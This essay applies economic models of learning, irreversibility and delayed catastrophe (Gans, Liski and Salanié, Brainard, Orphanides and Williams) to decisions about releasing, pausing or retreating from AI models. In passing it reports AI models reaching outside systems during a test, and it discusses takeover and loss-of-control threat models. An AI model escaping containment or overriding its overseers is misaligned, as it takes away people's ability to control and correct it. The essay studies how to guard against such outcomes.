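µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the cut-off is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. The simple rule had a cut-off of 25%. Between the two, the regulator should allow a technology that it expects to do net harm in the first period, because finding out is worth more than the harm. At µ = 30%, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2 and the second an expected gain of 0.63. A ban is worth zero. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the cut-off to 61%, but the payoff in the draft's own proof leads to d + δb.)

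A small trial does worse than a full one here. At µ = 30%, a trial at less than 22% of full scale would leave µ above 25% even if nothing went wrong, so the regulator would stop anyway. It would have accepted the trial's expected loss without any benefit.

#### When use is irreversible

Now suppose that the regulator can expand use after the first period but can't reduce it. If the danger comes to light, society is stuck with the scale x. If it doesn't, and µ has fallen far enough, the regulator moves to full use. The expected total is

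(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is the expected gain from using the technology at scale x now and at full scale later, regardless of what the early release reveals. The second part is the value of learning: with probability µx, the danger is discovered in time and the regulator avoids a net loss of d − b on the remaining 1 − x. Learning is worth most at an intermediate scale, because a very small release reveals almost nothing and a full release leaves no further deployment to stop.

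With the numbers filled in, the total is (x + 0.9)(1 − 4µ) + 2.7µx(1 − x). Setting its slope to zero gives the best first step:

x = 1/2 + (1 − 4µ)/(5.4µ)

At µ = 20%, the regulator's best first step is about 69% of full scale. That is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full release and 0.18 for a delay, which yields no new information in this model. The best first step reaches full scale when µ falls to 1/6.7, or about 15%.

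When µ is high, the regulator should compare the best trial with no use at all, which is worth zero. The trial is better until µ reaches about 28.6%, where its best scale is about 41%. Above that threshold, the regulator should allow no use. Gans's draft allows trials up to µ = 33% because it omits this comparison. At µ = 30%, for example, the best trial has an expected value of −0.07.

The table gives the best first step in each case. This assumes that one period settles the question in cases where evidence comes with time.

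| | µ = 10% | µ = 20% | µ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, evidence comes with time | Full | Full | None |
| Reversible, evidence comes only from use | Full | Full | Full |
| Irreversible, evidence comes with time | Full | None | None |
| Irreversible, evidence comes only from use | Full | 69% | None |

At µ = 20%, two regulators who hold the same belief and assume the same damage can reasonably choose zero and 69%, because they disagree about where evidence comes from. Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy*, keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

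The exact cut-offs assume only two periods, and reversibility matters even more over a longer horizon. If periods continue forever, with a discount factor of 0.9, the benefit of finding out early lasts much longer, so the cut-off for a reversible full trial rises from 39% to 77%. The harm from an irreversible mistake also lasts much longer, so the cut-off for an irreversible full release falls from 15% to about 3%.

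Larger damage leaves less room for learning by doing. With damage of 100 and two periods, the cut-off for a reversible trial is only 1.9%, compared with 1% under the simple rule. The regulator can withdraw the technology after the first period, but the harm done by then may far exceed the benefits of later use.

#### Which harms show up in a laboratory

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning". The assumption suits products that behave similarly in tests and in the world, such as drugs and building materials. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. Generative AI might demotivate students by making them harder to assess, but also give them new ways to learn. A short trial could reveal the first effect and miss the second. A social media algorithm might seem harmless at first and change behaviour only after wide use.

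For AI, this suggests that the two models apply to different harms. A laboratory can test whether an AI system gives useful instructions for making a pathogen before releasing it. It can't easily test what happens to schools or elections once millions of people use the system. The harms that are hardest to detect without real use are often gradual, which leaves time to respond. With a sudden catastrophe, learning by doing could mean discovering the danger only after the damage is done.

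What a regulator learns is also useful only if the regulator can act on it. Gans worries that AI development may concentrate on a few designs, so that by the time a harm appears there is no good alternative to switch to. His precedent is nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor designs more than safety or efficiency did. He therefore favours public funding for a wider range of AI designs, including ones the market neglects. The effect of spending on ways to limit harm, such as cyber-security, is less clear. It reduces the harm an early trial could do, but it also makes the trial's result less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid.

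### Testing on a few people first

In a newspaper-style commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. His formal model gives little support to very small experiments, because the chance of discovering a danger rises only in proportion to the scale of use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make an assumption more favourable to them. A test on n people yields information with probability

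(n/κ)^α

where κ is the number of people needed to be sure of learning something and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a test on 1% of κ has a 10% chance of yielding information. As α approaches zero, a handful of people is enough.

This assumption largely reconciles the other two models. At µ = 20%, with an irreversible release, the best first step under Gans's assumptions is worth 0.43. If a tiny test that the regulator could stop at any time revealed the truth, testing first would be worth almost 0.72, the same as when evidence simply comes with time. So the disagreement over whether to wait is partly a factual one about how much of the danger would show up among the first few thousand users.

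#### When developer and regulator disagree

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider the case where the developer is more optimistic than the regulator and neither can persuade the other. This weakens the usual economic remedy of making the developer pay for the harm. A developer that puts µ at 10% and has to pay for all damage after the fact expects to pay 0.4 per unit and keep 0.6, so it releases a model that a regulator that puts µ at 30% would stop. Limited liability makes this worse, because a developer can't pay for damage beyond its means.

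The regulator could instead charge for expected damage in advance, using its own estimate. At 1.2 per unit, the charge would exceed the benefit of 1 and stop the release. But the developer generally wouldn't run a test of the right size. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it sees more to gain from testing and tests on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to adjust the charge to the developer's private beliefs, and a developer that knew this would exaggerate its fears to lower the charge.

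The proposed policy has two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or caps the number of users in a test. It then uses the results to approve or withdraw the AI model. In the theoretical model, every developer wants to test with as many users as the cap allows, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. There, the policy also achieves the best outcome as judged by the regulator's beliefs, so it can be wrong if those beliefs are wrong.

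An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) concluded instead that testing with regulatory approval was not enough, because developers also chose how novel to make their algorithms and still made them too risky. Combining mandatory testing with liability for harm worked better. The 2026 version starts with an algorithm that the developer has already designed, so its case for testing and approval applies to the decision to release it. It doesn't show that the same policy would lead developers to build the right models.

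Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, as a real example of a limited release. They say that when they first presented the paper, people often thought it implausible that companies would deliberately limit a release to learn about risks to society. Glasswing is at least evidence that a company will restrict a model it could have sold widely. It is weaker evidence about how well such tests work, because the partners were there to secure their own software. Giving a model to vetted defenders may reveal a lot about what it can do but much less about how criminals would use it.

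Testing helps only if the regulator can act on the result. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator allows a model if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. That setup leaves out a reversible test before an irreversible release, which may be the most useful combination for AI.

### Hosted models, open weights and training

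None of these papers separates the main ways of releasing an AI model, so matching their assumptions to real decisions takes some judgement.

**Hosted access**, where customers use a model on the company's own servers, comes closest to Gans's reversible case. The company can admit users in stages, watch for misuse and close access if something goes wrong, so there is a good argument for releasing somewhat earlier than the simple rule allows. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm it has already done, such as helping someone steal data or design a pathogen. Access also becomes harder to withdraw as schools, hospitals and companies build their work around the model (in Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, η rises with use). The best time to learn from a hosted release is therefore while users can still easily go back.

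**Open weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can pass it on, so the developer can't reverse the release, limit it to a first step of 69%, or apply gradually rising caps on use of the kind that Koh and Sanguanmoo study. But the developer can offer hosted access first. In the example with µ = 20%, a full hosted release followed by a decision based on what it reveals is worth 0.92, while an immediate irreversible release is worth 0.38. These figures leave out any extra benefits of open weights, such as letting outside researchers study the model. Hosted use also can't reveal everything about an open release, since people who hold the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer would have to test for that directly before publishing the weights.

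**Training** a model doesn't in itself expose the public to it, and the developer can delete the result. It also lets researchers learn by doing, because some dangerous abilities can be studied only in a model that has them. On that view, training a model and then testing it privately looks like a reversible, low-risk experiment, provided the model stays contained. If someone steals the weights, or the model reaches outside systems during a test, as Anthropic's models did, the experiment is no longer fully reversible. A company that has paid for a training run may also find it hard to leave the model unused.

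The 2023 open letter that Gans discusses called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration, waiting six quiet months would by itself lower µ only from 20% to 19.6%. The letter's signatories wanted developers and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols. The case for the pause therefore depends on how much that work would reveal about the danger or reduce it, and on whether the work would happen without a pause.

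## What if the damage has already begun but has not shown?

In Gans's model of learning by doing, early use of a dangerous technology either reveals the danger at once or reveals nothing. In reality, early use could also set off a catastrophe that takes years to appear. Suppose thieves copied a model's weights last spring and need two years to build a weapon with it. Even if the developer stopped every release tomorrow, the attack would still come, and the months without one since the theft would be little evidence of safety.

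Economists have worked out how to plan for delayed catastrophes, though with climate change and pandemics in mind rather than AI. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) gives the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which would melt dramatically faster beyond some temperature. Nobody knows what that temperature is or whether the world has already passed it.

In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people infected with a virus. If the stock passes an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, which occurs after a random delay. The planner can observe the catastrophe but not the trigger. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice, which cracks before it breaks. After the crack, the skater can still head for the shore, and the harm depends on how far out they are when the ice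 breaks.

### The legacy of the past

Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred. This probability falls during quiet periods and rises whenever the stock reaches a level nobody has tried before.

Suppose a jump in AI capability had a 20% chance of triggering a catastrophe, which would then appear at a rate of 0.5 a year, or after two years on average. As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, t years with no visible catastrophe multiply the odds that one was triggered by e^(−λt), where λ is now 0.5. The table gives the resulting legacy for this case and for the 20-year average delay that Acemoglu and Lensman assumed.

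| Quiet time since the jump | Legacy, average delay 2 years | Legacy, average delay 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 3 months | 18% | 20% |
| 1 year | 13% | 19% |
| 2 years | 8% | 18% |
| 4 years | 3% | 17% |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 13% |

Liski and Salanié assume that the planner knows the average delay, but nobody knows it for AI. Four quiet years are strong evidence against the fast catastrophe but almost none against the slow one. If the two delays in the table are equally likely, the legacy after four quiet years is about 11%, mostly from the slow catastrophe.

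The legacy also depends on how fast developers reached the current level. Suppose they got there in four steps, each adding 5 percentage points to the original 20%. If they took one step a year and the last one today, the legacy is about 12%, because the effects of the earlier steps have had time to appear. If they took one every six months, it is 15%, and if they took all four today, it is 20%. This matters if AI is speeding up its own development. METR has found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

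So the same capability level can call for different policies. In the small example, the benefit is 1 a year. Suppose the catastrophe would do damage of 4 every year after it appeared, a loss worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. The regulator can order a one-year retreat to an older model, which gives up that year's benefit but prevents the damage if the catastrophe would have appeared during the year. A catastrophe that is already under way has a 39% chance of appearing in that year.

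Three months after the jump, retreating saves an expected 0.18 × 0.39 × 40, or about 2.8, which is well above the lost benefit of 1. Four years after the jump, it would save only about 0.5, so the regulator should leave the newer model in use. Retreating stops being worthwhile after about 2.6 quiet years, when the legacy has fallen to 6.4%.

The answer also depends on how much of the damage a retreat prevents. If it prevented only a quarter, it would save 0.7 even at three months and would not be worth ordering.

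### Carry on or retreat?

Liski and Salanié show that the best policy depends on two benchmark levels of the stock:

- Q_E is where the planner would stop experimenting if they knew that no catastrophe was under way. Going higher would bring too little extra benefit to justify the risk of triggering one.
- Q_D is the level the planner would aim for if they knew that a catastrophe was coming. The trigger no longer matters, so the planner weighs the benefit of a higher stock against the extra damage it would do when the catastrophe arrives.

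Let g be the gain from raising the stock slightly, h the risk that doing so crosses the threshold, D the damage from a catastrophe, and D′ the amount by which that damage grows with the stock. Then

at Q_E: g = k × h × D

at Q_D: g = k × D′

The factor k = λ/(λ + ρ) discounts the damage to its present value to account for the delay before it occurs, where λ is the rate at which a triggered catastrophe appears and ρ is the discount rate. If a catastrophe is about equally bad at any level of the stock, D′ is close to zero and Q_D is the higher benchmark. If the damage rises steeply with the stock, Q_D is the lower one.

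#### Fatalism

When Q_D is above Q_E and the stock starts below both, the planner never retreats. The stock rises until

g = k × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]

where π is the legacy. A larger legacy puts more weight on D′, which is the smaller term here, so the planner stops at a higher level. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If a catastrophe is probably on its way and restraint would do little to soften it, the planner might as well enjoy the benefits in the meantime.

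For instance, suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 40 at any capability level, and another jump in capability has a 10% chance of triggering one if none is under way. Discounted for the delay, the expected loss from the jump is about 3.3 × (1 − π), where π is the legacy, the probability that a catastrophe is already under way. The expected loss is 3.2 four years after the last jump, when the legacy is 3%, and 2.7 three months after it, when the legacy is 18%. If the choice is to jump now or never, a regulator should therefore reject a jump worth 3 at four years but accept it at three months.

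In a pandemic simulation where the planner puts a high weight on the economy, infections settle at 50 in the model's units if there is no legacy, and approach 110 as the legacy grows. In a simplified climate example, the planner sets no limit on total emissions once the legacy exceeds a critical level, which makes a catastrophe certain.

Fatalism has much less effect when there is only a small chance that a catastrophe has already been triggered. An 18% chance reduces the expected harm from triggering a new one by 18%. That can change a close decision, but 82% of an enormous harm is still enormous. Fatalism could justify recklessness about human extinction only for someone who was nearly certain that it was already too late.

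#### Temporary retreat

When Q_D is below Q_E and the legacy is large enough, the planner should reduce the stock. This limits the damage if a catastrophe is on its way, and it adds nothing to the legacy because the planner is only returning to levels already tried. As time passes without a catastrophe, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and lets the stock grow again.

Liski and Salanié simulate a planner who puts more weight on preventing deaths and starts with infections at 230. Any legacy above zero justifies starting with a complete lockdown, and a larger legacy justifies a longer one. Infections eventually return to 230 in every case, because the legacy doesn't change the long-run level of the stock. That level is Q_E or, if the stock had already passed Q_E, its previous peak. In the climate version, reducing the stock isn't worthwhile when the legacy is small, so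 the planner holds it where it is.

Both planners may face the same legacy and respond in opposite ways, depending on whether a lower stock would reduce the damage when the catastrophe arrives.

Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could help explain why similar Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially uncontainable, which they interpret as a belief in a large legacy. Finland and Norway acted as if they could still prevent a catastrophe. This explanation fits the model loosely. Under fatalism, a smaller legacy lowers the level at which infections stop rising, but it doesn't justify a lockdown that drives them down. When a lockdown is the best policy, the reason is a larger legacy.

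### Why uncertainty can raise early action

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a planner who can slow the growth of the stock but can't reduce it. Each action brings an immediate benefit and adds to the stock. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives jumps from zero to a constant. A catastrophe ends all further benefits, however large the stock is. Three effects determine how boldly the planner acts.

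The irreversibility effect favours caution. If the tipping point is still ahead, every action brings it permanently closer, so the planner does less than they would if only the present mattered.

Guillouet and Martimort call the second one the pseudo-learning effect, because the planner receives no signal except survival. Each day without a disaster makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead. This good news makes the planner more cautious, because restraint is useful in this model only if there is still a tipping point to avoid.

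The end-of-support effect works in the other direction, raising actions again as the stock nears the highest level at which the tipping point could lie. By then the planner is almost sure that the stock has passed the tipping point, so there is little left to protect.

In one numerical example, a planner who ignored the future would choose an action of 2. There is a 90% chance that the tipping point is at a stock of zero, in which case it was passed at the start, and a 10% chance that it is at a stock of 10. A planner who considers the future starts with an action of about 1.85, because the tipping point has probably been passed already and restraint would then be pointless. If the planner knew that the tipping point was at 10, the first action would be only 0.59.

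By time 4.9, survival has cut the probability that the tipping point was at zero from 90% to about 6%. From then until the stock reaches 10, the uncertain planner is the more cautious of the two. The stock still reaches 10 sooner because of the bold start, at time 18.3 instead of 24.7. The end-of-support effect is tiny in this example. It is much stronger when the tipping point could lie anywhere in a range, because actions then climb back to 2 as the stock nears the top of that range.

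Uncertainty can also favour caution. Guillouet and Martimort also consider a planner who starts with no legacy. Under some technical conditions, that planner should start more cautiously after coming to think that the tipping point is slightly more likely to be close ahead. Believing that we may already have passed it has the opposite effect on early action, although both beliefs sound pessimistic.

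The difference also matters when officials change. In a companion paper, *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) imagine a series of decision-makers who each take office with the same prior and ignore the quiet years before them. These decision-makers tend to act too boldly early on. If they also overestimate the chance that the tipping point has already been passed, a cap on early action helps, provided the other possible tipping point is near enough or far enough away. If they underestimate that chance, a minimum level of action may be better. The official who most needs a cap may therefore be the one who believes it is already too late. Guillouet and Martimort expect institutions with longer memories, such as independent agencies, to have less need for blunt caps.

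### Does any of this apply to AI?

The trigger for harm from AI could come well before the harm is visible. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. This could be years before any AI system holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon release their own. In another, AI has become so profitable that political opposition prevents any slowdown. In the third, persuasive AI has damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. He adds that people might lose control gradually, with no single threshold.

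#### What is the stock?

Capability is the obvious candidate for the stock. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes evolving limits on how capable AI becomes. The company's preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This is a serious problem because calculating a legacy depends on knowing when the stock reached each new level. A model could become much better at reasoning, and so reach an untried level of capability, while its perplexity stayed the same.

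*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses capability as the stock in an economic model of AI. Moving to a stronger model carries one risk, called step hazard, and keeping a model in operation carries another, called state hazard. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. Gan defines hazard as the chance that a catastrophe happens now, so a step completed without a catastrophe leaves no step hazard behind. If the harm took time to appear, some of the risk from the last step would continue into the pause.

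For stolen or published weights, the more important stock may be the number of copies in circulation rather than capability. For economic dependence, it may be the amount of work that people have handed over to AI.

#### Can it go down?

A developer can go back to an older hosted model, but it can't recall published weights, and people who have learned how to build a model won't forget. Hosted use therefore resembles the stock in Liski and Salanié's model, while open weights and technical knowledge are closer to the stock in Guillouet and Martimort's.

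Most proposals for slowing AI don't involve a retreat. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building stronger models while everyone kept using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as before. That would hold capability steady and let the legacy fall, but use could keep growing, and society would be just as exposed to a catastrophe already on its way.

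The legacy also falls slowly relative to the pauses under discussion. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that its head, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. These waits are meant to slow AI's improvement of itself, not to give hidden damage time to appear, and they would do little to help with that. In the example with a two-year average delay, 14 quiet days lower the legacy from 20% to 19.7%, and 90 days lower it to 18.1%. Halving it takes more than a year and a half.

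#### Would acting now reduce the damage?

How much a retreat would still help depends on the harm. If a dangerous system still runs only on its developer's servers, shutting it down could prevent most of the damage, so the case for a temporary retreat is strong. If schools and hospitals have come to rely on an unreliable model, reducing their use of it would also help. If criminals already have the weights, withdrawing the hosted version would achieve much less.

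In Liski and Salanié's model, the only way to limit the damage is to reduce the stock. With AI, people could also use the time before the damage shows to build defences. Gan treats safety knowledge as a second stock, which lowers the hazard of every later model. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Doing safety research first and then resuming development cuts that to 8%, even with safety research at the lowest productivity that lets this plan meet its targets for risk and delay. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Knowledge that makes the next model safer may also be no help against one that has already escaped. Useful defences against an escaped model would be more like patching software, securing laboratories that handle pathogens and planning for emergencies.

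Fatalism is also a convenient belief for a company that profits from carrying on. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. The reasoning is similar, since one company's restraint achieves less once the danger is already in the world. But a claim that it is already too late is much harder to check than a rival's public release. Anyone making that claim should have to show both that the damage already set in motion is large and that nothing done now would reduce it.

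Unlike the planners in these models, AI developers can look for signs of a trigger, as Anthropic did when it searched its old transcripts for break-ins. Suppose an audit three months after the jump would detect 80% of catastrophes already under way and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower the legacy, the probability that a catastrophe is already under way, from 18% to about 4%. Without the audit, it would take another 3.2 years with no visible catastrophe to lower it as much.

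## Do rules designed for well-informed actors stay optimal when everyone is learning?

The planners in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Liski and Salanié's don't know whether a disaster is coming, but they know how their own policies work. A real regulator has to guess how much a security rule will improve security, and developers have to guess how strictly the regulator will enforce it. A policy that would be best if both were well informed may do badly while they are still learning.

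Economists have studied this problem mostly in monetary policy. When a central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down, unemployment also rises for a while. The bank doesn't know exactly how strong these effects will be, and households and firms don't know exactly what the bank will do next. Economists weren't studying AI, so applying their results to it is an extrapolation.

### When only the policymaker is uncertain

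In one special case, uncertainty makes no difference to the best policy. Suppose developers' security falls short of what they need by a gap g, and a regulation of strength x closes βx of it. Random events then widen or narrow what is left. If the regulator wants to minimise the square of the remaining gap, its expected loss is

(g − βx)² + variance of the random events

The regulator can't affect the variance, so it should choose x = g/β, as it would if there were no random events. If it doesn't know g, it should use its best estimate. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and the Bank of England's *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* credits the result to Theil in 1964. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), the result holds only if the economy is linear, the policymaker knows its structure, the loss is quadratic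 and shocks simply add to the outcome.

The cut-off rule for releasing a model has a similar property. The expected gain from release, b − µd, is linear in µ, so an official who thinks it equally likely that 10% or 30% of such models are dangerous should act as if the figure were 20%. This no longer holds once the official can learn something before a later decision.

For AI, the least plausible of these conditions is the quadratic loss, which treats excess security as being as bad as an equal shortfall. Suppose a developer's best estimate of the security it needs is 50 on some scale, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 10. With a quadratic loss, it should aim for 50. If each point of shortfall is instead nine times as bad as each point of excess, it should aim for about 63, the level that has a 90% chance of being enough. If the standard deviation doubles, the target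 rises to about 76. The developer therefore needs more security when it is more uncertain, even though its best estimate hasn't changed.

#### Brainard's case for doing less

Certainty equivalence also fails if the policymaker doesn't know how strong its own policy is. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that this kind of uncertainty changes the best policy significantly. Suppose the effect of a unit of regulation has mean β and standard deviation σ. The expected loss, leaving out random events, is now

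(g − βx)² + σ²x²

The second term grows with x, because a stronger response also has a less certain result. Setting the slope to zero gives

x = g × β/(β² + σ²)

With β = 1 and σ = 0.5, the regulator should respond with 0.8 per unit of gap instead of 1. Alan Blinder, an economist and central banker, advised policymakers to work out the best response ignoring uncertainty "and then do less" (quoted in *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy*, 1999). *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument over time and finds that the policymaker should adjust gradually.

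Choosing the cautious response over the full one makes a modest difference in this example. For a gap of 1, the expected loss is 0.20 with the cautious response, 0.25 with the full one and 1 with no response. So Brainard's result supports trimming a policy whose effects are uncertain, but gives little support for doing nothing.

It also applies only to uncertainty about the policy. If the policymaker is unsure how fast the problem will grow when left alone, it should do more. Suppose a response of strength x causes a loss of x² and closes x of a gap of 1. The rest of the gap is multiplied by a growth factor, and the damage is the square of the result. If the factor is known to be 1, the best response closes half of the gap. If it is 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the best response closes two thirds, because leaving the gap open is now risky. Orphanides and Williams (2004), in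 *Imperfect Knowledge, Inflation Expectations, and Monetary Policy*, similarly report that the central bank should respond more strongly the less certain it is about how persistent inflation will be.

An AI regulator faces both kinds of uncertainty. Doubt about whether licensing works is a reason to rely on it less, but if the regulator has a tool it trusts, uncertainty about how quickly AI systems will improve one another is a reason to act more firmly.

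#### Wieland's case for doing more

Brainard's policymaker acts once and learns nothing from the result. The economist Volker Wieland argued for acting more strongly in order to learn. Random events can easily hide the effect of a weak policy, so the policymaker learns more about what works from a stronger one.

Suppose the effect of a unit of regulation is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, which gives the same mean and standard deviation as before. A new gap of 1 opens every year, and a response of strength x reveals the true effect with probability x/2. Once the regulator knows the effect, it can close every later gap, apart from random events. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best response while still uncertain is about 0.88. Learning offsets a good part, but not all, of Brainard's caution in this example.

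This is the same kind of argument as Gans's case for learning by doing, except that here the policy is the experiment. If a regulator requires outside security audits of only one small developer, it may never find out whether audits prevent theft. It would learn much more by requiring them of half the industry. But the argument depends on the regulator facing the same problem again and being able to change course, so it is weaker for a rule that would be hard to repeat or repeal.

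### When the public is learning too

In the examples so far, outcomes respond mechanically to regulation, but in practice they also depend on what people expect. For example, firms that expect inflation raise their prices in advance, which helps to cause it. Similarly, a developer that expects lax enforcement may spend less on safeguards, which makes the regulator's job harder.

Orphanides and Williams (2008), in *Learning, Expectations Formation, and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy*, tested what happens to a central bank's best policy when the public has to learn. They fitted a small model to American data from 1968 to 2004. Its equation for inflation is

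inflation = 0.5 × expected inflation + 0.5 × last quarter's inflation − 0.294 × unemployment gap + shock

The unemployment gap is the difference between unemployment and its natural rate, the level at which the labour market puts no pressure on inflation. A second equation links unemployment to its own past, to expectations and to interest rates. The central bank wants to minimise

variance of inflation + 4 × variance of the unemployment gap + variance of interest-rate changes

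Orphanides and Williams first worked out the best policy for a public with rational expectations. Under this gentle policy, when a shock raises inflation by about 1.3 percentage points, the central bank raises interest rates by only about 0.3 points. That is enough because everyone knows what the bank will do later and expects inflation to come down.

They then replaced this public with adaptive learners, who each quarter update a set of equations that predict inflation, unemployment and the interest rate from their recent values. The most detailed version has 30 coefficients. How fast the learners adapt depends on a number called the gain. At the baseline gain of 0.02, each quarter's data counts 2% less with every quarter that passes, so the average age of the data they use is about the same as in an ordinary 25-year sample. The learners forecast reasonably well. Their typical error in forecasting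 inflation one quarter ahead is 1.43 percentage points, compared with 1.35 in an economy where nobody needs to learn.

Even so, the loss from the supposedly optimal policy doubles. The table shows the loss from four policies in simulations covering 10,000 years each.

| Policy | Informed public | Learning, gain 0.01 | Learning, gain 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for an informed public | 6.65 | 8.63 | 13.39 |
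| The same method with reweighted goals | 6.65 | 8.20 | 10.23 |
| Simple rule using the level of unemployment | 6.97 | 8.17 | 9.78 |
| Simple rule using the change in unemployment | 7.43 | 8.97 | 10.66 |

The gentle policy fails because it relies on the public's confidence that inflation will fall. People who are learning see inflation stay high for a while and raise their forecasts. Higher forecasts push inflation up, which seems to confirm them.

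For the second row, Orphanides and Williams had the bank act as if it cared less about unemployment and interest rates than it really did, and they chose the new weights separately for each gain. At a gain of 0.02, the best weight on unemployment falls from 4 to 1.2 and the best weight on interest rates from 1 to 0.2. The resulting policy fights inflation harder, which keeps expectations steadier.

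The policy that failed was the one most closely tailored to what informed people would do. The simple rules have only two adjustable numbers each. Orphanides and Williams chose those numbers for an informed public too, but the simple rules work much better than the tailored policy when the public is learning. So a rule designed for well-informed actors doesn't always fail when they turn out to be learners.

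Compared with the policy that is best for an informed public, the simple rule based on the level of unemployment does about 5% worse if the public is informed and 27% better if it learns at the baseline gain. A central bank choosing between the two should therefore prefer the simple rule if it thinks there is at least about an 8% chance that the public is learning. This calculation averages over two known possibilities. Policymakers who can't assign probabilities might use worst-case rules instead.

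#### How a gentle policy can lose control

An earlier, simpler model from Orphanides and Williams's 2004 paper shows how this kind of failure unfolds. A run of inflationary shocks like those of the 1970s hits the economy. The first adds 2 percentage points to inflation, and the rest fade out over about four years. The central bank cares mainly about output, so it responds weakly.

With an informed public, inflation peaks at about 4.5 points above the bank's target and slowly returns to it, but when the public is still learning, inflation gets stuck more than 8 points above target while output stays well below normal. This happens because people have watched inflation persist and concluded that it always will. By the end, they behave as if the bank's target had risen by 5 points.

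A central bank that cares equally about inflation and output avoids this outcome, although inflation still takes longer to settle than with an informed public. When the public is learning, the bank's best response to each point of excess inflation also rises from 0.6 to 0.75. In *Comment on "Imperfect Knowledge, Inflation Expectations and Monetary Policy"*, Evans (2003) called the paper's key arguments persuasive.

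Brainard advises a policymaker that is unsure how strongly its policies will work to do somewhat less, but a policymaker whose public is learning from its actions should do somewhat more. Neither result settles what a policymaker in both situations should do. Still, a regulator that cites Brainard as a reason for restraint has left out the effect of public learning.

### Rules that don't need the unobservable level

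A central bank may also be wrong about the natural rate of unemployment, which nobody can observe. *Inflation Targeting under Imperfect Knowledge* (Orphanides and Williams, 2006) studies an economy in which natural rates drift and the central bank has to estimate them.

Many policy rules use the level of the unemployment gap. The best known comes from the economist John Taylor. In the version that Orphanides and Williams use, the interest rate should be

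natural interest rate + expected inflation + 0.5 × (expected inflation − target) − 1.0 × (unemployment − natural unemployment)

Suppose natural unemployment has risen to 6% but the central bank still thinks it is 4%. The bank will think the economy is weak when it isn't, and will keep its interest rate 2 percentage points too low until it discovers the mistake. Meanwhile, the public learns from the resulting inflation.

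A difference rule avoids this by setting the change in the interest rate:

change in interest rate = 1 × (expected inflation − target) − 3 × change in unemployment

Neither natural rate appears in the rule. If the interest rate is too low for any reason, inflation rises above target and the rule keeps raising the rate until inflation comes back down. In 1898, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had already pointed out that banks didn't need to know the natural rate of interest, because they could raise their rates when prices rose and cut them when prices fell.

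Orphanides and Williams compared the rules at the same learning speed as before, but in a slightly different model, so the losses can't be compared with those in the earlier table.

| Rule | Public has to infer the inflation target | Public knows and believes the target |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's original rule | 32.9 | 26.4 |
| Best rule using levels | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| Difference rule | 13.7 | 12.0 |

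Announcing a target helps under every rule, but changing the rule helps more. If a bank uses the best level rule, announcing a target that everyone believes can cut its loss by 3.4, while switching to the difference rule without announcing a target can cut it by 7.8.

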